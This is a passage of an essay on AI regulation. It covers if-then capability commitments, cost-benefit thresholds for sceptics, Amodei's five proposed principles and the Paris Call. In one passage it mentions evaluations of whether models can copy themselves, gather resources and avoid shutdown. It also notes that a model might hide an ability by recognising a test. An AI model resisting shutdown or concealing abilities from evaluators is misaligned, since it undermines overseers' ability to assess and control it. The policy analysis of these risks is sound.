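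Sceptics and worried experts can also agree in advance on what should happen if a model shows a particular ability. The newsletter Transformer gives the general form of these if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the company would have to prevent determined criminals from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model. Until a model has that ability, the company only has to make a plan and keep testing. If the sceptics are right and the ability never appears, the company never has to put the safeguards in place.

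This builds the value of waiting into the rule, but people still have to agree on what to do once the ability appears. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. At 1%, spending $1 billion to avert half the loss is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $200 billion. At 0.12%, the loss would have to exceed about $1.7 trillion. The sceptic would accept many more measures after the discovery, but still far fewer than the worried group would want.

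Transformer acknowledges that tests for dangerous abilities need to improve. A model might fail to show an ability because testers prompted it badly, or because it recognised the test. On enforcement, Transformer prefers a law that makes companies write commitments and keep them, without fixing the details, because nobody yet knows enough to choose the right triggers. That leaves companies free to set the triggers too high. But Transformer warns that if legislators start work only after a model has reached a trigger, a law could take another two years.

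### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei says his view of regulation changed as the evidence did. In 2025, Anthropic supported transparency laws. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding rules like those for aircraft. A sceptic could agree that regulation should follow the evidence but deny that the evidence has arrived.

His November essay sets out five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

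1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training an advanced model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test these models, and the government can block training or release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one.
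5. Legislation moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

A sceptic could reasonably vote for half of Amodei's programme. The first and third principles, and the testing in the second, mostly produce evidence and are similar to the measures that Casper and colleagues and Bommasani's group both favour. The power to block a model is a substantive rule, so it needs a stronger justification. The last two principles would probably have the largest drawbacks, because they could delay useful medicines and software along with dangerous systems. They resemble the $50 billion measure that only the worried participant would support.

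Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. To stop China from catching up during a slowdown, he would block its access to advanced chips and American data centres. How much a slowdown would help China therefore depends on how well export controls work, which is disputed.

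Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may do research to improve later ones, and it postponed its next training run from November to January. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. Anthropic probably doesn't already wait that long because a company that waited three months alone would fall behind its competitors. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

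*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's call met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But the next day, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is plausible for the licensed tests, which could be expensive. However, a limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leading companies first, including Anthropic, and might give others time to catch up.

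The companies also differ over the burden of proof. Under Amodei's second principle, the government could stop a model that presents an unacceptable risk, so officials would presumably have to make the case. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safety measures work before they build smarter systems. This difference could decide the outcome when evidence is scarce, because a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous would go ahead under Amodei's principle but not under the rule OpenAI's leaders want.

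Congress may not pass either version. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with the Democrats.

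### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which also appears on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere.

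The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised ways to shut systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

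Signing the Paris Call cost the companies very little, which helps explain why ten of them agreed. But a cheap measure can be poor value. Suppose a declaration costs $10 million and averts a thousandth of a $2 trillion loss. Its threshold probability is 0.01 ÷ (0.001 × 2,000), with amounts in billions of dollars, or 0.5%. That is five times the threshold for the $1 billion measure that averts half the loss, so the median sceptic should prefer the more expensive measure. A deadline for outside tests, or an agreed definition of when testing is "appropriate", would make the Paris Call somewhat more expensive to sign and probably much more useful.
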